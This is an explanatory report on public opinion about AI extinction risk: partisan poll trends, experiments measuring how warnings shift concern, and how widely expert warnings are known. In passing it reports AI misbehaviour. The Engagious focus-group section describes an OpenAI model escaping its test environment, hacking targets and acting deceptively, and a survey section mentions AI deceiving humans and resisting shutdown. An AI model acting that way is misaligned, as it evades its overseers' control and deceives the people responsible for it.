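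| May 2026 (YouGov) | AI is developing too fast | 77% of Democrats | 68% of Republicans |
| 13–15 September 2026 (Politico) | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| 18–21 September 2026 (YouGov) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

In the spring of 2023, Trump voters were ten points more likely than Biden voters to see AI as a threat to humanity. In September 2026, Trump voters were ten points less likely than Harris voters to see a risk of that kind. The polls used different wording, but that should affect the gap between groups in the same poll less than the overall level of concern.

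The change seems to have been recent. In April 2026 the parties were only four points apart on YouGov's extinction question, which could easily be chance in a sample with 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans. Some of the difference between that gap and YouGov's 17-point ideological gap comes from comparing parties rather than ideologies. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so liberals could already have been much more worried than the average Democrat. Most of the gap may also have opened between April and September.

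The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. It was 24 points when YouGov asked in September whether the risks of AI were very serious, which would have covered jobs, privacy and any other risk people had in mind. In the Politico poll, the 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters, according to Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

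### Are people following their politicians?

Senior politicians did not split neatly along party lines in September 2026. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place. President Trump dismissed the extinction warnings and opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would get ahead.

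Loyal conservatives had a strong cue from Trump and a contrary one from Cruz. If Trump's cue had been decisive, we would expect conservatives to have become less worried since 2023, but their level of concern did not change. The warnings may have raised their concern while Trump lowered it by about the same amount, but we cannot tell from a poll whether this happened or neither had any effect.

Many Republican voters also disagreed with Trump about what to do. Landymore reports that in the Politico poll, 44% of his 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. The same pattern had appeared in the spring, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 53% of Republicans thought the government, then run by their own party, had done too little to regulate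 AI, compared with 77% of Democrats.

A cue from a distrusted politician explains the liberals' change better. Trump spent 2025 and 2026 promoting AI as an economic priority, and his adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear. Liberals who dislike Trump may have become suspicious of a technology he was promoting. But they could have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to him, such as fear of losing their jobs or dislike of the companies' owners.

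Evidence from Britain hints that political values matter even without American party leaders. NatCen (2025), a British social research organisation, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see the benefits of AI in a range of uses. People on the left may worry more about who gains power and who loses income when a new technology arrives. The study covered uses of AI, not extinction, so it can explain a gap in general attitudes more easily than a gap in fear of extinction.

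Climate change is the usual comparison. A 2012 study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined many surveys of Americans into a regular index of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, and compared its changes with possible causes. Statements by party leaders and the state of the economy had a large effect, while extreme weather had no detectable effect. By then, the two parties' leaders had been arguing about climate change for years, whereas a Republican senator and a left-wing one were alarmed about AI in the same week. There are also far too few polls on AI extinction to repeat this analysis, since YouGov has sometimes gone nine months between polls.

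Several other studies suggest that AI is still much less partisan than climate change:

- Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. They called it "a relatively nonpartisan issue".
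- Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. All the personal characteristics it tested, including gender and spirituality, explained only 8% of the differences in concern.
- The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from February and March in which voters trusted neither party to deal with AI. In October, Ortutay and Sanders likewise found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

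The Annenberg centre asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Any question that names Trump and Harris will divide people by party, so this is a poor test of whether they disagree about AI. Better evidence from the same survey is that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Harris and Trump would have handled AI regulation about the same, roughly twice the share who said so about the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, concluded that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

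Most of these studies date from before September, so they cannot rule out a gap that opened later. The strongest sign of one comes from responses to YouGov's question on whether the risks are very serious. If the party-cue explanation is right, the gap should grow as Trump and the Democrats repeat their positions, and conservatives should start to worry less.

### A public that already disliked AI

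Lichtenberg proposed a different reason for the response to Coxon. By September 2026, Americans were already angry about electricity bills, data centres and jobs, so they were ready to believe the worst about AI companies. There was no such backlash when Hinton gave his warning in 2023.

The anger is well documented. In a February poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of voters named higher electricity costs as their main concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Lichtenberg reports that at about that time, several pollsters found that opinion on data centres had turned from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Later surveys by Gallup and YouGov found that at least 71% opposed having one built locally. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the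 first three months of the year. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

Expectations about jobs also worsened. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

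Public hostility could have affected both how far Coxon's post spread and how many people believed it. The timing only partly fits an effect on spread. The public had already turned against data centres when the 1,100 employees published their letter in July. The signatories included people more senior than Coxon, among them Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but politicians reacted much less to the letter than to Coxon's post. So a hostile audience may have been necessary for the reaction in September, but it was not enough. Coxon's post also told a simple personal story, and a colleague publicly put a number on the risk. Lichtenberg adds that luck can start an availability cascade, for example if a few large accounts happen to share a post early.

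If hostility to AI by itself made people fear extinction, the groups that disliked AI most should have been the most afraid, and groups that turned against it should have become more afraid. Polls from before September don't show this:

- **Independents** were the most negative political group in a Fox News poll in April, with 64% holding an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. In YouGov's survey that spring, they were the least worried about extinction, at 38%.
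- **Adults under 30** became much more wary of AI in daily life. In the Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. But their concern about extinction fell, from 60% in YouGov's revised poll of April 2023 to 43% in its spring 2026 poll.
- **People aged 65 and over** moved in the opposite direction. The share who were more concerned than excited hardly changed, at 61% and then 59%, while concern about extinction rose from 30% to 44%.

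Each YouGov survey had only a few hundred people in every age group, and the revised 2023 poll had a different questionnaire, which may have affected the answers. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such large changes among young and old people. Dislike of AI and fear of extinction seem to be fairly separate opinions, at least until someone connects them.

Coxon's post may have made that connection. People who already thought that AI companies were raising their bills and threatening their jobs then heard from an employee that the companies were also risking their lives. If so, many people listened because of the existing backlash, and the warning led them to think of extinction. This fits the view that messaging amplified public fear much better than the view that messaging created it, because 45% of Americans were already concerned about extinction five months before Coxon resigned.

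Older complaints about AI persisted after the warning. In AP-NORC's October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was still losing his job to self-driving trucks. Before September, only 6% of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues in a poll by the online magazine The Argument.

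## How much does a warning change people's minds in an experiment?

A warning about AI extinction usually raises people's concern a little. In the largest experiments, people who had just read five alarming headlines rated the danger about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who had read none. Researchers who used whole articles, videos or talks found bigger changes, but most had no comparison group, so they probably overestimated the effect.

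An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of ChatGPT, which the polls of 2023 could not do because the warnings came that spring, soon after ChatGPT. The experimenter decides at random who reads a warning. On average, the people who read it and the people who don't will have used ChatGPT equally often and seen the same news, so a large difference between their answers must come from the warning.

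### Five headlines and a comparison group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with short opening passages, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in the subject of what they read.

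Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various problems, or to be capable of causing them. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the group that had read the extinction headlines than in the control group.

| Experiment | Scale | Rating for catastrophic risks | Rating for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,000 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
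| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | 1 to 10 | +0.31 (could be chance) | +0.14 (could be chance) |

"Could be chance" means that the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by luck alone. The rise in extinction concern held up best, but it was small, between 3% and 7% of the length of the scale.

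The rating also combines two beliefs, since someone can become convinced that AI is capable of wiping out humanity without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. But the consistent effect was on the original question, about capability, so their results are better evidence on whether headlines make extinction seem possible than on whether they make it seem likely.

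The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI. In February, the extinction headlines raised ratings for present harms by almost two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for catastrophes, perhaps because reading five grim stories makes people feel worse about AI in general.

People who had just read about extinction still rated catastrophes as less likely than present harms. A rise of a quarter of a point looks much more like a warning strengthening existing concern than creating it.

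### Did the headlines distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does. They found one result in its favour. In May 2024, among 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain, those who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In a larger sample in June, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. In both experiments, people who read the headlines thought present harms slightly more likely, but neither difference was significant.

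Hoes was not trying to defend extinction warnings. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the announcement of the results, in which Hoes contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The post criticizes the phrase but points out that any bias it revealed would have been against the finding.

The result applies to the opinions of individuals, and participants could rate both dangers as high as they liked. Bender and Hanna's complaint was largely about senators and regulators, who have limited time and must choose what to spend it on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk changes what institutions fund, study or regulate. Hoes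 was also careful about this, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

### Mentioning the technology leaders

If people take their opinions on AI from prominent figures, naming those figures in a question should change the answers. YouGov tested this in its revised poll of April 2023. It randomly gave each of 1,000 Americans one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

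- The plain version asked only whether they would support or oppose a pause. 57% supported it and 22% opposed it.
- Another version began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and quoted their fears. 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it.
- The longest version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

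Mentioning the leaders raised support by four points, and mentioning their critics lowered it by one. Only about 330 people answered each version, so a gap of up to about seven points could be chance. The true effect of the leaders' names might be zero or as much as ten points. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect.

YouGov had asked the version mentioning the technology leaders a few days earlier, in the poll of 20,810 people, and 69% supported a pause. When it asked the same question again, support was 61%, and this eight-point drop is twice as large as the effect of mentioning the leaders. Support may have faded as the letter left the news. People in the later poll had also just answered a long series of questions about how humanity might end, and the two samples differed slightly. The timing of the question and its place in the survey seem to have mattered more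 than whether it mentioned the leaders.

This is a weak test of fear, because people can support a pause for many reasons, including worry about their jobs. Some people who saw the plain version had probably read about the FLI letter in the previous two weeks, so they already knew what YouGov had left out.

### Articles, videos and written arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival, tested complete news items rather than headlines. In December 2022 it asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed each of them an article or video, and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

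In April 2023 it repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items, each shown to 50 people. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Share who trusted the outlet | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) | Rise in average estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | over 80% | 1.5 | about 8 points |
| CNN, interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | over 80% | 1.5 | about 9 points |
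| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus of New York University | over 80% | 1.3 | about 9 points |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 80% | 1.3 | about 11 points |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | over 80% | 1.3 | about 4 points |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | 55% | 0.9 | about 4 points |
| Fox News, video of the White House response | 62% | 0.7 | about 8 points |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. That is plausible, and it would fit the idea that the public takes its worry from sources it considers reliable. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video was about the government's reaction to other people's concerns, which may explain why it alarmed viewers less than an article about AI going rogue. The video raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did, but raised concern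 only half as much. Inconsistencies like this are to be expected with 50 people per item.

These rises in concern are between 7% and 15% of the scale, compared with 3% to 7% for the Zurich headlines. An article or a ten-minute interview may well be more convincing than a headline. However, the Observatory had no control group, and everybody answered the same question immediately before and after reading a warning. People asked the same question twice like this can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and some will answer accordingly.

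AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows why a control matters. In 2024 the research group asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something nearly as bad, showed each person one written argument, and asked again. Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

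One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was less effective at raising their estimates, but it still beat two of the serious arguments. AI Impacts calls the survey small and "scrappy", so the exact ranking means little. Still, some of the change in people's estimates in studies like this evidently has nothing to do with the content of the warning.

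The argument from expert opinion did worst. This seems to count against the idea that the public gets its worry from experts, but there may be a simple reason for it. According to a commenter on the results, the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Before reading anything, participants had given an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who starts near the average and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to worry less. Expert warnings could therefore make worrying about extinction more respectable while lowering people's estimates of its probability.

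Counterarguments made a large difference in AI Impacts' experiment. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The main round left the counterarguments out, and slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. YouGov found no such effect when it quoted critics of the FLI letter, perhaps because it gave their conclusion in one sentence without their reasons.

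People also report changing their minds more often than their before-and-after answers show. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate gave participants about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, and 79% said, when asked, that they had become more concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, which compared people's answers before and after, only a fifth gave higher answers afterwards.

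### Extinction compared with other messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They tested these on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

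Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offered several psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect to their own lives. They acknowledged that they had taken these ideas from research on other subjects and had no direct evidence that the ideas explain reactions to AI.

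A ranking like this doesn't show how much any message changed people's beliefs. Even if all 18 messages had terrified everyone, one theme would still have come last. Someone might also believe that AI could end humanity and see no point in a petition about it. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower the average a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly because of one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist, and its average was close to neutral without it.

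The study is evidence against the idea that warning of extinction is an especially effective way to stir up the public. Based on its results, a campaigner who only wanted to do that would talk about jobs instead. The study didn't survey investors, so it doesn't rule out companies using talk of extinction to impress them.

### A receptive audience at Harvard

The largest changes came from people who had chosen to listen. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. After the talk, which lasted about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*,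 so the person who gave the warning also helped measure its effect.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. People had to pick from seven ranges, so this was a move of one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

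How much people moved depended on how much they already knew:

- The 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none of them went down.
- The 31 who had heard a moderate amount went up by 10 points.
- The 32 who had heard a great deal went up by three points.
- The 10 who called themselves experts went down by four points, though only two of them changed their answer.

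Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI extinction and people who had read a little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the people who had read a little gave higher ones. Perhaps a first warning is unusually frightening and the fear wears off, or perhaps people who follow the debate have heard more of the counterarguments. Either explanation would make the effect of a warning smaller over time than it appears right after the talk.

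We shouldn't expect the same result from the general public, because these people chose to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title. Some may also have given higher answers to be polite after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The survey can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of being in a room full of people who seemed to agree with it.

### Chief executives and an escaped model

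Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the companies' own warnings frighten people. Engagious, an American research firm, ran the tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had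 not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives found the story persuasive.

The different reactions to the executives fit the party-cue explanation and match the national polls, in which liberals have become much more worried about extinction since 2023 while conservatives, according to YouGov, have hardly changed. But participants were reacting to three particular men, and nobody tested whether conservatives would have believed a warning from a politician they liked. None of the studies in this section compared a warning with the same warning plus a reminder of the speaker's financial interest, which would be the best test of whether suspicion of the industry weakens its message.

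The change between rounds is harder to interpret because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. For example, it dropped an unconvincing claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm published no scores or group sizes with these findings, and four groups cannot represent the country. If the incident did make the difference, evidence of real misbehaviour may frighten people who are unmoved by a famous name. The participants still heard about the incident from a script written to persuade them, so this too was messaging, though it described a real event.

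Engagious did not say who commissioned the groups. The aim was evidently to find arguments for AI regulation, because the firm tested a "pro-safety" script against a "techno-optimistic" one and recommended an order in which to present the dangers. That aim is a reason for caution about its finding that the pro-safety script worked well. The finding that executives' names did not help is more credible, since it disappointed the people running the test. Participants supported the six proposed regulations in the first round whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

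### Could warnings produce an 11-point rise?

Monmouth's 11-point rise in worry between 2015 and January 2023 is a useful size to test against the experiments. A rough estimate of a warning's national effect is:

*rise in the national share who are worried = share of people the warning reaches × rise among those people × share of that rise that lasts*

The middle number has to be calculated from average scores on a scale. Suppose a pollster counts everyone above some dividing line on the scale as worried. A five-point scale has four possible lines, and the rise in the average score equals the sum of the rises in the share of people above each line. If the Zurich headlines moved people across all four lines equally, a rise of 0.25 points means that the share above each line rose by about 6 percentage points (0.25 ÷ 4), and a rise of 0.28 means 7 points. By the same method, the Observatory's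 largest rise, 1.5 points on a scale with ten lines, is equivalent to 15 percentage points.

The other numbers in this table are assumptions. None of the researchers measured how many people a warning reaches or how long its effect lasts.

| Assumptions | Share of people reached | Rise among them | Share of the rise that lasts | National rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, cautious | 50% | 6 points | half | 1.5 points |
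| Headlines, generous | 90% | 7 points | all | 6.3 points |
| Full articles or videos, cautious | 50% | 15 points | half | 3.8 points |
| Full articles or videos, generous | 90% | 15 points | all | 13.5 points |

Only the last row reaches 11 points, and it requires nine out of ten Americans to read or watch a whole item, keep all of their new worry, and respond as strongly as people in a study with no control group. Under the cautious assumptions about reach and fading, a warning would have to raise worry by 44 points among the people it reached to produce a national rise of 11 points. Since 55% of Americans were not worried in 2015, it would have to change the minds of four-fifths of the unworried people it reached.

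Repeated exposure to headlines can raise worry further. Suppose everyone sees several sets of headlines, each set adds six points, and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next one. Worry would be six points above the baseline after the first set, nine after the second, 10.5 after the third and just over 11 after the fourth. If the headlines reached only half the population, the rise after four sets would be under six points.

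This assumes that the fourth warning is as frightening as the first, but the results from Harvard suggest otherwise. It also assumes that the rise is concentrated among people who had seen or heard the warnings, but in Monmouth's polls the people who had heard most about AI were about as worried as the rest. Direct exposure to warnings could plausibly explain a few of the 11 points but is unlikely to explain most of them.

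Converting the shift on the scale into a share of people could give a figure that is too high or too low. If most of the people who moved were near the line between "not too worried" and "somewhat worried", the headlines would change a poll by more than the six or seven points assumed here. The maximum effect, if nobody crossed any other line, is 25 to 28 points. At that maximum, if half the population saw the headlines and half the effect lasted, the poll would rise by about seven points.

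### What the experiments leave out

All of these studies measured opinion within minutes of the warning, or at the latest by the end of the event. The Observatory acknowledged that it had looked only at short-term effects. Search data compiled by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that interest fades quickly. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked worldwide in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November hardly affected them. But people can stay worried about something after they stop searching for it.

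Participants in an online study have to read the warning, while most people who come across one on their phones scroll past it, so in this respect the experiments exaggerate its effect. They also leave out the rebuttals that usually surround a warning in the news. In AI Impacts' first round, such rebuttals were enough to push estimates down.

Other features of the studies make warnings look weaker than they are. Each participant in an online experiment reads the text alone, but outside the experiment, friends and colleagues can repeat a warning and spread it further. Someone unmoved by five headlines may react differently when a brother-in-law brings up the subject at dinner. An experimenter could imitate this by having groups of friends read and discuss a warning, but none of these researchers did.

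By February 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment, the FLI letter, Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement had all been front-page stories. Many people in the control group must have known about them, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines on a public that had already read many. People who were easily frightened by the 2023 warnings may already have been worried when the experiment began, and would have been just as worried in either group. The effect of the first warnings could therefore have been much larger than a quarter of a point. To measure it, researchers would have had to run the experiment before 2014, or find people who still haven't heard that anyone thinks AI could end the human race.

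## How much have people heard of expert warnings, and does AI extinction come to mind unprompted?

Only a minority of people think of AI extinction unprompted, though that minority has grown in the United States since 2022. No pollster seems to have asked a national sample about the FLI letter, the CAIS statement or the resignations of 2026, so nobody knows how many people have heard of the experts' warnings. Many people who tell pollsters that AI could end humanity have given the idea little thought, so their worry is hard to trace to any source.

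### What people name without a list

The Existential Risk Observatory, which also ran the tests of news articles and videos, has asked Americans the same open-ended question in four surveys. Respondents list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and the Observatory counts those who mention AI.

| Survey | Named AI | Approximate number of people | Margin of error |
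|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 21 | 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 | 4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 45 | 4 points |
| Latest survey | 24% | 72 | 5 points |

The last two columns are based on about 300 people in each survey. The overall rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be chance, but the first increase is barely larger than chance could produce, and the second could easily be chance.

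Hinton left Google and CAIS published its statement between the April 2023 and April 2024 surveys. If these events made many more Americans think of AI as a cause of extinction, most of the effect had faded by April 2024. Over almost the same period, the share who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% to 39%. Unprompted mentions did not fall, so how readily people think of AI extinction and how much they worry about it can change separately.

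The Observatory found its participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They probably spend more time online and hear more about AI than most Americans. The Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI but not "technology". It called the method rough, said some participants did not take the questions seriously, and did not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. The surveys are better evidence of a rise in mentions of AI than of how common those mentions are in the whole population.

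The Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" and everyone else "unaware", which can mislead. Someone who has read the CAIS statement but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to cause extinction counts as unaware. The Observatory accepted this point but doubted that it made much difference, because few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction. A British survey suggests that the limit of three answers matters more than the Observatory thought. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults for the three most likely causes, and about nine in ten gave three usable answers. Some may have given three only because the form had three spaces, but anyone who filled them with other dangers could not also name AI.

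Elsey and Moss also used Prolific, but adjusted their results to match the adult population. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI in answer to an open question, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. A year earlier, 17% of Britons had chosen AI from YouGov's list. The open question produced the lower figure for AI even though most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only two causes, which might have held down the figures from its list. Climate change scored higher without a list.

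Elsey and Moss offered two explanations for AI's lower score. People may never think of AI extinction unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a list and realize it is an acceptable answer. The second explanation would also change the meaning of the American figures, because if warnings from famous scientists made the fear more respectable, more people would write it down even if no more of them believed it. Embarrassment is probably weaker in an anonymous online survey than in conversation, though.

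In the United States, by contrast, the Observatory's latest unprompted figure, 24%, is higher than the 16% of Americans who chose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025. It would be surprising if seeing a list made people less likely to name AI. The Observatory's participants may be more interested in AI than the average American, or public opinion may have changed between the two surveys.

The British survey also bears on party cues. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's 2024 manifesto notably did not raise concerns about it. Elsey and Moss had no firm explanation and advised caution. Reform voters were less likely to name climate change, which may have made them more likely to name AI instead, as seems to have happened with American Republicans.

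### Who has heard of the warnings?

Almost all Americans have heard of AI. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, and only 5% had heard nothing. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, more than a third had heard nothing about recent developments in AI. But people can hear about AI every day through advertisements and homework scandals without hearing a warning about extinction.

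In April 2023, YouGov described the FLI letter in a question about a pause, but it reported no question about whether people already knew of the letter.

There is only indirect evidence of how many Americans heard about the 2026 resignations. Views of Coxon's post could include people in other countries, so they can't be converted into a share of Americans. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of American adults had heard of Claude, the main product of Coxon's employer, Anthropic, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. So about three months before Coxon resigned, about half of them did not recognise Claude, even with Anthropic's name printed beside it.

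It is hard to measure how many people have heard of a particular AI story. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) described a scandal in which Musk's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of women and children, and asked people how they felt about it. Thirteen percent wrote that they had not heard of it. The true share was probably higher, because people who learned of the scandal from the question could have written that it was disgusting without mentioning that they had not heard of it. A better method would be to ask whether people had heard of several warnings, one of them invented, and use the share who claimed to have heard of the invented one to correct the other results.

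People can also hear of an event without hearing the warning attached to it. According to Fortune (2026), much of the public saw the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman as an internal company matter. Someone who remembers that episode, or a later resignation from OpenAI, may not know that anyone involved was worried about human survival.

### Do people who know more worry more?

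If warnings caused the worry, people who had heard them should be more worried. In Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls, though, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as the rest. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports a survey that tested 2,000 American adults on what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 79% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of those with moderate scores and 48% of those with low ones.

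The scores overlap with exposure to warnings, although they measure something else. People earned points for knowing that AI could already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. These are standard examples in warnings about extinction, so people who had read such warnings would have scored higher. People with low scores were also less enthusiastic about AI's benefits. Only 68% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI, compared with 91% of those with high scores. Low scorers may have been less engaged with the survey and more inclined to give neutral answers to everything.

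People with low scores were less likely than others to have thought about the long-term impact of AI on society, but 70% said they were concerned about it. Concern among those who hadn't thought about it may have come from their surroundings, a general distrust of technology, or the pollster's question.

### Believing in extinction without caring much about it

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll by the online magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

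Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. This also means that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not expect it to cause extinction, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or something else.

The voters who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher may have been sincere. People asked about political issues tend to name problems that affect them now, such as prices, and extinction may seem too distant or too large for a politician to fix. But anyone who truly expected AI to kill their children would presumably care about that more than about petrol prices, so many of the 27% must have meant something weaker than the words suggest.

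Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compared this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected the right to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Court overturned it. If the same is true of AI, an accident could turn shallow worry into strong worry without any new messaging.

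YouGov (2025) found even more belief in extinction, and more confusion, in an October 2025 survey for Yahoo. It showed Americans five predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to come true at some point in the future:

- 64% thought AI would probably be able to perform any intellectual task a human can.
- 63% thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.
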